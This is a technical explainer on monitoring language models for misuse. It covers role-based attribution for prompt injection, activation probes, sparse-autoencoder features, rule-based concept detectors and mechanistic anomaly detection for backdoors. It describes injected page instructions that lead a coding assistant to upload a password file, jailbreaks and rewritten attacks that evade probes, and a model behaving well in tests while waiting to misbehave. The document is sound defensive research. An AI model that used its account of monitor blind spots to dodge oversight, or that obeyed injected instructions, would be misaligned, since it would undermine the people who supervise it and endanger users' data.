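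Retraining can also change attributions harmlessly. Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, drew on their work with the European Central Bank, where machine learning helps find errors in financial data. They point out that the explanation for exactly the same case may change when a model is retrained. An operator who sees different attributions after an update therefore can't assume that the data changed.

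Taly and Sato give an example in which attribution drift is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In training, the second input was always 0, so the model learned to copy the first input and was always right. If the second input becomes 1 in every live case, the model is always wrong, but its attributions don't change, because it never used the second input. If every live case instead has a first input of 1 and a second of 0, the one feature the model uses has drifted, but every answer is still correct.

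For these reasons, an attribution alarm on a tabular model is best treated as a reason to investigate. An operator who receives one alarm a week has time to do that, but a coding assistant that has to decide within seconds whether to run a command doesn't.

### From columns to tokens

The loan model has an income column for every applicant, so its developer can record what income normally contributes. The coding assistant has no such columns, since a token like "install" might appear in the user's request, in a web page or nowhere. Nigenda and colleagues had this problem when customers wanted to monitor text. They averaged the vectors for all the words in a text and checked how similar the result was to the training examples, instead of tracking individual inputs. This can detect a change of subject, but it can't show which part of the text drove an output.

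A better option is to group tokens by role, meaning where they came from. The coding assistant's input has four main roles: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, retrieved pages, and the results of other tools. A developer can then score the same four roles for every request, however different the words are. Google Cloud recommends similar grouping for tabular models, such as adding up the attributions of a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose into one score for the type of loan. It also adds up the scores for the individual numbers in a vector, and a developer would do the same to get a single score for each token.

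The developer also has to choose which output to explain. For a classifier, Taly and Sato suggest explaining the class the model chose, or always explaining one class, such as "fraud", if it matters most. The equivalent for the assistant is the command it is about to run. Explaining its whole reply would mix the command with commentary and pleasantries that matter much less.

Adding up scores by role favors long inputs. Suppose the user's request has 20 tokens that contribute 0.05 each, and a web page has 2,000 tokens that contribute 0.001 each. The request totals 1 and the page totals 2, so the page appears to dominate simply because it is long. Averaging, however, dilutes a short instruction hidden in a long page, just as it does with activation scores.

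Deleting a whole role at once avoids both problems and also handles repetition. If an attacker puts the same instruction on two pages, either page alone might be enough to raise the probability that the assistant uploads the password file from 0.001 to 0.6. Deleting one page at a time then leaves the probability at 0.6, so each page gets a contribution of log(0.6/0.6), which is zero. Deleting both together gives a contribution of about 6.4, which Shapley values would split between the pages, at 3.2 each. Shapley values are also practical at this scale, because four roles make only 16 possible sets, so each command needs at most 16 runs of the model.

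### Why hourly averages won't find an injection

The tabular products monitor for changes across many requests, whereas an injection usually affects one. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests in an hour, and retrieved pages normally account for 0.30 of the total attribution. If one request contains an injection and its page accounts for 0.90, the hourly average rises by 0.00006, which no threshold would distinguish from ordinary variation.

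The monitor therefore has to score each request separately, and the usual settings may not work for this. For example, normal attributions might be 0.50 for the user's request, 0.30 for retrieved pages, 0.15 for the system prompt and 0.05 for other tools. If an injection makes a retrieved page rank above the user's request, the NDCG is 0.91. This is just above Amazon's alert level, so the monitor misses the injection and raises no alert.

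It is more sensible to compare the page's influence directly with that of the user's request, as CausalArmor does. The normal balance still varies by task, since looking up a version number should depend on the page, while writing a sorting function should depend mostly on the request. A monitor with a single baseline for both would either raise false alarms on lookups or miss injections in tasks that rarely use pages. A developer could keep separate baselines for different kinds of command, but would need more harmless examples to set them.

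Separate baselines still wouldn't solve the problem with the 24 authorised actions that Ahad and colleagues built, all of which looked more like attacks once a tool supplied one of the values. The researchers designed these cases to be difficult, so 24 out of 24 isn't an estimate of the false positive rate in ordinary use. A developer measuring that rate has to include authorised actions that depend on outside material, because testing only on tasks where the assistant ignores the page would make the monitor look much better than it is.

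### Attention as a cheaper signal

Language models already compute attention weights, which resemble attributions. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head normally puts 0.7 of its weight on the user's request, but only 0.2 when the assistant has just read a page containing a prompt injection, the monitor could use that drop as its score without deleting any inputs or running a backward pass.

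A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token, then passes the result on. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. Later layers may then amplify or cancel either contribution. Deleting the page and rerunning the model directly tests the page's effect on the command, which attention weights can't do.

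Monitoring attention can also reduce computation by less than expected, because much of the software that runs language models quickly never stores the full set of attention weights, and the developer may have to recalculate some of them. The developer also has to select the useful attention heads, since a model can have hundreds or thousands and most do something unrelated to following instructions. Selecting them well takes labelled examples with and without injections, as training a probe does, and the attention monitor may learn the same accidental differences between those examples as a probe would, such as the layout of a notice or the length of a page.

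## Training probes on a model's activations

The labelled examples that an attention monitor needs can also train a probe. Training a probe takes six steps: collecting the examples, choosing a layer, recording activations, fitting the classifier, combining the token scores, and validating the result on unfamiliar traffic. The procedure is much the same whether the probe is meant to detect injections, deception, or requests for help with cyberattacks.

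### Collecting labelled examples

Real examples of harm are scarce and real user data is often private, so developers usually have a language model write at least some of the training examples. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 examples, which included real user traffic and attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled.

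A probe may need only a few hundred training examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts on between 10 and 590 synthetic examples. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model, probes for high-stakes situations improved little beyond 110–170 examples, and most probes for harmful replies improved little beyond 110–350. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

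The difference came mostly from the variety of conversations each concept covered. Each concept included four to six kinds of conversation, and about 7 to 11 examples of any one kind were enough for half the eventual improvement on that kind. For high-stakes situations, a probe trained on one kind also worked on the others, with an AUROC of 0.98. For instruction-following, the AUROC was 0.80, so the training data had to include every kind.

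A developer can run this check before the monitor runs on live traffic. For the coding assistant, the developer would label each injection by where it was hidden (a web page, a code comment, a bug report), train the probe on one kind, and test it on the rest. But Checkervarty measured AUROC, so an alarm that must keep false positives very rare may need more examples than these.

The harmless examples need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. Some of Checkervarty's test sets pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that has only learned to recognise the topic does no better than chance. Kramár and colleagues use "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. For the coding assistant, hard negatives should include harmless notices with the same layout as an injection.

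### Choosing a layer and recording activations

People usually start by training probes on the middle layers, because early layers have combined little information from different tokens and the last layers are closely tied to predicting the next token. This is a loose rule, since Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes worked about equally well up to the final layer.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguish test prompts from real use. On five of six models, the probes worked best in layers between the middle and the end. On the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, a probe that read the prompt's last token worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the researchers also tried averaging over all the prompt's tokens. A developer should compare several layers and reading positions on examples kept out of training.

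Another option is to end the prompt with a question that leads the model to gather the relevant information at the final token. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, then read the activation at that token. The added question requires extra computation from the main model and can delay its reply.

The developer records activations by running the model over every example and saving the vectors. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk when the probe reads a single layer, because they could then try many classifiers without running the model again. If each vector has 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations take up 24 gigabytes for 3,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, and 8 gigabytes for a single prompt of a million tokens. Storage also grows with each layer recorded, so Anthropic recomputes activations instead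 of storing them when it trains its production classifiers, whose probes read many layers.

Because of rounding, the same text can produce slightly different activations on different hardware settings. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or numerical precision altered fewer than one verdict in a thousand when probes read the prompt. While the model was writing its reply, rounding sometimes changed which token it chose, and the verdicts changed almost only in those cases. Overall accuracy understated how often verdicts changed by a factor of two to nine, so comparing verdicts case by case is better.

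### Fitting the classifier

The standard method is logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability:

z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the case is unsafe. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

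Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for unsafe examples and 0 for harmless ones. A probability of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.20 if the example is unsafe and 1.70 if it is harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can easily fit accidental details of those examples. Developers limit this by adding a penalty for large weights. Cunningham and colleagues made the penalty 100 times stronger for probes trained on averages and then applied to single tokens, because scores for single tokens vary much more.

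Kramár and colleagues improved on linear probes by first passing each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. They trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. Selecting the best version typically lowered the test error by only 0.003, while switching from an averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

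However, their linear probes may have been weaker than necessary. On a set of public classification tasks, the linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.94 in earlier work. The researchers blame the gap on training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

### Combining token scores

The simplest way to combine the token scores is the mean, which suits properties spread throughout a text, such as its subject, but dilutes a short injection. If an injection's ten tokens score 5 and the rest of a 10,000-token page scores 0, the mean is:

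(10 × 5 + 9,990 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.005

The same injection would give a mean of 0.5 on a 100-token page. Catching it on the long page would require a threshold 100 times lower, which harmless pages would probably exceed through ordinary variation.

The maximum is 5 on both pages, but with this measure, longer pages are more likely to cause false alarms. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. A harmless page of 1,000 tokens would then cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens would do so 63% of the time.

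A moving average reduces the effect of isolated high scores. At each token, Cunningham and colleagues add half the new score to half the previous average, and they use the highest average reached. A single score of 5 among zeros raises the average to only 2.5, while ten 5s in a row raise it to almost 5.

An attention-weighted probe learns which tokens to count most. It computes a weighted mean:

score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

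In this formula, yⱼ is the activation of token j after any processing by the small network. The learned vector q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. Most such probes add up the results of several of these calculations, called heads, each with its own q and v. The monitor can keep running totals of the sums in the numerator and denominator, so each new token needs only a small update.

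Attention weighting delays dilution without preventing it. If q·y is 4 for the ten injected tokens and 0 for all the others, each injected token has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for an ordinary token. The combined scores would be:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 1.8 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
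| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to solve this. It replaces each head's weighted mean with the head's highest score on any token, then adds up the heads:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Suppose one head gives high scores to commands that send data elsewhere, and another to mentions of credentials, though real heads may not be this easy to interpret. If the highest scores are 3 for "upload" on the first head and 4 for "password" on the second, the total is 7, regardless of the page's length or where the words appear. MultiMax can combine evidence from distant parts of a text this way, but it has the same problem with false alarms as the maximum.

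Their compromise, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted mean over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Text outside the stretch can't dilute an injection, and a single odd token usually has less effect than it would on a plain maximum.

### Testing on unfamiliar traffic: the Gemini probes

A probe can do well on held-out examples from the same source as its training data and still fail in use. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even ordinary typos rotated the activation at the typo by 43–56 degrees, although the effect faded quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads a single token is most vulnerable when that token is close to a typo, so validation data should include untidy text.

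Kramár and colleagues made all their test data differ from the training data in some way. Their probes had to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests can look very similar to defensive security work and ordinary programming. They trained the probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. They also set the thresholds using prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts.

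Other tests used multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and very long inputs. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained requests that overlapped with the training data.

The table shows results for the main designs and for Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The last column is the paper's weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks.

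| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
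| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The attention-weighted probe did almost as badly on long inputs as the linear mean. It missed 88% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts, although the paper at one point attributes the probe's difficulty to too many false alarms. MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

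Two fixes worked. One was to train the attention-weighted probe on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The other was to use the rolling attention probe, which did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. The rolling probe is much more practical for a developer who expects to retrain often.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model rewrite them, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at a design similar to MultiMax without being given one. Its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, missing 4.8% of long attacks and raising false alarms on 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle inputs unlike those used in its development.

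Neither repair solved multi-turn attacks. The rolling attention probe still missed about a quarter of them, perhaps partly because the training data included only 41. On attacks rewritten to avoid detection, the same probe missed 42%, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model. In their results, two of the language models, Flash and Pro, had lower weighted errors than every probe, although the researchers write that one probe outperformed all the language models. The uncertainty is large enough that the exact ranking may not mean much, but the best probes seem to have come close to the prompted models.

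Google has since deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and the researchers say their findings informed the deployment. They call it successful but don't give the probes' detection or false positive rates.

### How large a classifier does a probe replace?

A developer could also train a smaller language model to act as the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with four such models, which used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the main model. All the monitors read only the prompt and had to detect attempts to obtain information about biological weapons.

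The researchers used a version of AUROC that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and puts them on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A production monitor normally has to operate below 1%, a range that makes up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis in ordinary AUROC.

| Monitor | Illustrative cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
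|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to the 25% classifier |

The retrained layer is an intermediate option between a probe and a separate classifier. The developer copies the model's final layer and trains the copy to classify prompts as harmful or not, leaving the original unchanged. The copy can use everything the earlier layers computed. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead didn't clearly improve the results.

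These results favour reusing the main model's computation, but the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The small classifiers might also have done better with more training. More importantly, the human attackers who supplied some of the test prompts had no access to the probes and were trying to get past different classifiers on different models, so the study can't show how well the probes would withstand someone trying to evade them.

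### Sparse-autoencoder features

Using one probe per behaviour becomes awkward when a developer wants to detect dozens of behaviours or know why an alarm went off. Instead of raw activations, the classifier can take its inputs from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features. Almost all features are zero for any given token. Because so few are active at once, each often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a street address. Training the autoencoder requires no labels, and several probes can share its features.

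Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a live use of this method. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a classifier on those features to label each token. The training messages were synthetic, to avoid using customers' personal data, and the final tests used real messages in English and Japanese.

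Goodfire, the vendor, reports that the feature-based probes kept more of their accuracy on real messages than probes trained directly on activations. The feature-based probes reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal information. (F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.) Goodfire estimates that its method costs 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models that perform about as well. Rakuten deployed the probes.

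The gap between 96% and 51% combines the effects of using activations and training on labelled examples, since the prompted model had no such training. A small text model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the task matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information, and beat it when partial matches counted. The probes also read a separate model that runs alongside Rakuten's main one, so getting the activations takes extra compute, which it doesn't for Gemini. Goodfire argues that once that model is running, adding another probe takes little compute and doesn't affect the existing ones.

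Goodfire acknowledges that most earlier studies found no general advantage for sparse autoencoder features over raw activations, and some found that the features worked less well on unfamiliar data. In its own tests, the features did better on Japanese and mixed-language data, but not on English alone. A developer should probably start with an ordinary probe and try a sparse autoencoder if that probe does badly on real traffic.

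### Combining small concepts with written rules

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, break the behaviour itself into parts. Their system detects 23 small concepts, which they call cognitive elements, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "create content". A developer then writes rules that combine them. The rule for phishing is:

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

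The bracketed terms cover telling someone to click on something, telling them to provide something, and the presence of personal data. For a tax scam, the rule is "threaten AND taxation", so an ordinary question about taxes shouldn't trigger it. Developers can change a rule without retraining the detector, and they can see which concepts and tokens caused an alarm.

To train the detector, the researchers collected 300 short texts for each concept and asked the model to revise each one while thinking about the concept. They recorded its activations as it wrote, then trained a small neural network to recognise all 23 concepts. On the open model Mistral-7B, layers 13 to 26 worked best. Within those layers, reading the output of the attention heads gave an average detection rate of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for the hidden states.

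A language model wrote the test conversations, which covered nine categories of misuse and included 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each category. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99. In a comparison with GPT-4, GAVEL detected 86% of conversations about tax scams, its lowest rate, and 100% of those with romance scams or anti-LGBTQ content.

Its false positive rate depended heavily on the harmless data:

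| Harmless conversations | GAVEL | Classifier trained on whole misuse categories |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the nine categories, main test | 0–2% | 0–35% |
| General conversations from UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| Everyday dialogues from DialogueSum | 0.8% | 0% |

The rules worked as Rozenfeld and colleagues intended on related subjects, while the classifier trained on whole categories wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations about phishing. But GAVEL raised more false alarms than that classifier on both sets of general conversations. At a false positive rate of 8.8%, it would flag 88,000 of every million harmless conversations. Its false positive rates on related subjects also varied between experiments. For online shopping scams, the rate was 0% in the main test, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in the experiment on where to read activations.

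The way GAVEL combines tokens may explain some of these false alarms. In most of the experiments, a concept counted as present if the detector found it anywhere in the conversation, so a rule could combine a threat near the beginning with a mention of tax much later. Searching the whole conversation also protects against dilution. When the researchers surrounded harmful material with unrelated text, GAVEL still detected 87% of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GPT-4's detection rate fell from 90% to 12%. But as with the maximum, longer conversations give the detector more chances to make a mistake. A developer could use a shorter window, but would then miss scams that develop over many turns.

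## Detecting ordinary outputs produced in an unusual way

Probes and GAVEL's rules both require someone to describe the harmful behaviour beforehand. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without that description. The developer supplies only trusted examples, in which the model is working normally. The monitor should then flag any output produced by a different mechanism, even if the output looks ordinary. For the coding assistant, the trusted examples might be package installations that users requested. The monitor should flag the same command if the assistant issues it because of an instruction on a web page.

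### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano posed the problem in a 2022 Alignment Research Center post that proposed looking for the normal reason behind a model's behaviour. He imagined a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner can't tell these cases apart by reading the output. But the model presumably arrives at its prediction differently in each case, and the owner can collect plenty of examples in which nobody touched the cameras.

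In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, discussed the difficulty of establishing how anomalies relate to bad behaviour and of defining a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

The first difficulty can cause both false alarms and misses. A model given a new kind of problem may combine its components in a new but harmless way, which could trigger a false alarm. If a model behaves well during testing only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave, it has the same motive in the trusted examples as in the eventual attack, so a detector that compared motives would miss the attack.

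Nobody has completely solved the second difficulty, so in most experiments researchers use a statistical substitute. They assume that a different mechanism will move some measurements, usually activations, away from their values in the trusted examples.

### Measuring distance from normal operation

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance between a new case's activations at one layer and their average over the trusted examples. Calculating it means inverting the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. With only two numbers, x and y, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the distance is:

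d = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two numbers. Suppose it is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the average in a straight line, but their scores are very different:

| Point | x² − 2ρxy + y² | Divided by 0.36 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | 14.4 | 40 | 6.3 |

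The trusted examples often include points like (2, 2), where both numbers are fairly high, but hardly ever points like (2, −2), where one is high and the other low. Neither number is unusual by itself, so a monitor that checked them separately would miss the difference.

This distance is harder to calculate for real activations. The covariance matrix for vectors of 4,000 numbers has about eight million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than numbers in each vector. One remedy is to measure distance only along the directions in which the trusted examples vary most, but this can discard the most useful information. The point (2, −2), for example, stands out because it lies in a direction where the trusted examples vary little. In tests by the research group EleutherAI, this restriction lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80.

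The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal cases form a single cloud. Suppose the trusted examples form two tight clusters on a line, one near −10 and the other near 10. Their average is 0, so a new case at 0 gets a distance of zero, even though no trusted example is near it.

The local outlier factor handles this better because it compares each case with its nearest neighbours. It works in roughly three steps:

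1. Find the new case's nearest trusted examples, say the closest 20, and estimate how densely they surround it. The shorter the average distance, the higher the density.
2. Estimate the density around each of those neighbours in the same way.
3. Divide the neighbours' average density by the new case's density.

A score near 1 means that the new case is in as crowded a region as its neighbours. If the case is 0.5 from neighbours that are typically 0.1 from each other, the score is about 5. In a looser cluster, where neighbours are typically 0.5 apart, the same gap would give a score of about 1. The full definition also smooths out very short distances. This method requires the developer to keep all the trusted activations, whereas the Mahalanobis distance requires only their average and covariance matrix.

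Both scores apply to one layer at a time. Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that developers have no labelled anomalies, so they can't test which layer works best. Johnston and colleagues also combined the scores from all the layers into one. On one task, a detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 on single layers and 0.96 after combining them. On another, the detector reached 0.81 on its best layer, but combining the layers lowered its AUROC to 0.32. This is worse than chance, which means the combined score tended to rate the anomalies as more normal than the normal cases.

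Another option is to join the measurements from all layers into one vector before scoring. When EleutherAI tried this with Mahalanobis scores on attributions, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for scoring the layers separately and combining the results.

### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that can produce the same answer in two known ways. EleutherAI fine-tuned models for this, which it calls "quirky", on questions attributed to different characters. The model learns to answer as accurately as possible when the prompt names Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it names Bob. A typical question is whether the character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a correct "yes" could come from either method.

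The detector is trained only on Alice's examples and has to flag Bob's. In the first version of the test, from 2023, the average AUROC was 0.95, but a detector could have scored well just by checking whether the prompt contained the name Alice. EleutherAI then created 16 names that the model should treat like Alice and 16 that it should treat like Bob. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. This made detection as hard or harder on nearly all the tasks.

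The trusted examples also came only from the easiest quarter of each dataset, while the test questions came from the hardest quarter. This imitates a real problem, since developers can check a model's reasoning on easy questions but may have to rely on it for hard ones.

Johnston and colleagues ran the test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open models. They compared detectors that read activations with detectors that read attributions for the attention heads. Running the model again with each head altered would be slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

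effect of a head ≈ (average output − actual output) · gradient

The gradient measures how the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" changes when the head's output changes slightly. The method gives one estimated effect per head. It resembles gradient times input, but it scores the model's internal components instead of parts of the prompt.

### Results by task and model

The table shows AUROCs for the local outlier factor, with scores combined across layers:

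| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | Not reported | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
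| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Natural language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

The detectors did very well on arithmetic, but their results on other tasks were inconsistent. On natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attribution detector scored 0.957 on Mistral but only 0.553 on Llama. The activation detector was close to chance on Mistral. A developer who had tested only Mistral would have concluded that the attribution detector works reliably on this task.

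However, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on the natural language inference, science and hemisphere questions in the evaluation set. There may have been little for a detector to find, so these results are weak evidence against the method. The city populations task is a fairer comparison because both models learned Bob's rule on it. The activation detector's AUROC on that task was 0.987 on Mistral but only 0.581 on Llama.

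Running several detectors is not enough to solve this problem. The AUROCs of the two activation scores, Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly did well or badly on the same tasks and layers. Activation and attribution detectors were less correlated, at 0.60, which suggests that they pick up somewhat different information, but simple ways of combining them did not improve average performance.

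The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they gave different ones. For attributions on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.844 when the answers matched and 0.840 when they differed, so the detectors were not just detecting wrong answers. They may still have been detecting which character the prompt named, however, since fine-tuning taught the model to distinguish the two groups of names. The activations could contain that information whether or not the model then used Bob's rule.

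The scores would also make fairly weak alarms. If normal and anomalous scores both followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 20% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch about 54%.

The change from easy to hard questions may also cause false alarms that AUROC doesn't show. EleutherAI plotted activations from a middle layer of Mistral for questions about city populations. Alice's and Bob's cases separated clearly in one direction, and Alice's easy and hard questions separated substantially in another. This second difference may hardly affect AUROC, which compares Alice's hard questions with Bob's hard questions. But if a developer chose the threshold using easy questions, many of Alice's hard questions might cross it.

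Johnston and colleagues got better results when the detector could examine the whole batch of test cases at once. Their best method rescales the batch using the trusted examples, then looks for directions in which the batch varies more than it should. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The method is useful for reviewing logs, but it won't help stop the first attack. It also works best when there are enough anomalies to form a visible group. Bob's cases all follow one rule, but a batch of real traffic might contain a single injection, or several that have nothing in common.

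### Can the trusted examples explain the output?

An attacker who knows that a monitor reads activations can try to make harmful activations look normal. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does not use activations. It changes the model's weights slightly and checks whether the new output and the trusted outputs respond in the same way.

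The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how an example in a model's training data affects its behaviour elsewhere. The classical formula requires inverting a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is impossible for a model with billions of them. A newer version replaces this calculation with a covariance:

influence = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)]

Here ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z when the model has weights w, and φ(w) is the loss on the output under examination. Loss is low when the model considers an output likely. Keenan and colleagues adapted the formula so that z can be any trusted example, including one the model never saw in training. The detector then works as follows:

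1. Run the model normally and record its answer to the new input.
2. Create many slightly different versions of the model by adding random noise to its weights. Small corrections keep the weights close to the originals and preserve performance on a separate set of trusted data.
3. Measure each version's loss on the recorded answer and on every trusted example.
4. Calculate how strongly the new answer's losses correlate with those of each trusted example, and average the results. A low average raises an alarm.

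Four versions are enough to illustrate the idea, using invented losses:

| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Harmless new case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anomalous new case | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

The model's performance on the harmless case rises and falls with its performance on the trusted example, which suggests that both depend on the same weights. Its performance on the anomalous case responds to different changes.

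A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. In theory, it should produce its outputs in an unusual way. To stay hidden, it must not disturb the model's normal performance, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that normal performance doesn't need. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognised handwritten digits. It took 208 directions in the space of weights to account for 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) on clean images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger. The proof behind this prediction uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and nobody has verified the pattern in a large model.

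### How well functional attribution detects backdoors

On image models, Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They measured success with the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A perfect defence scores 1 if the attack always succeeded without it, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The best new method for assessing cases one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

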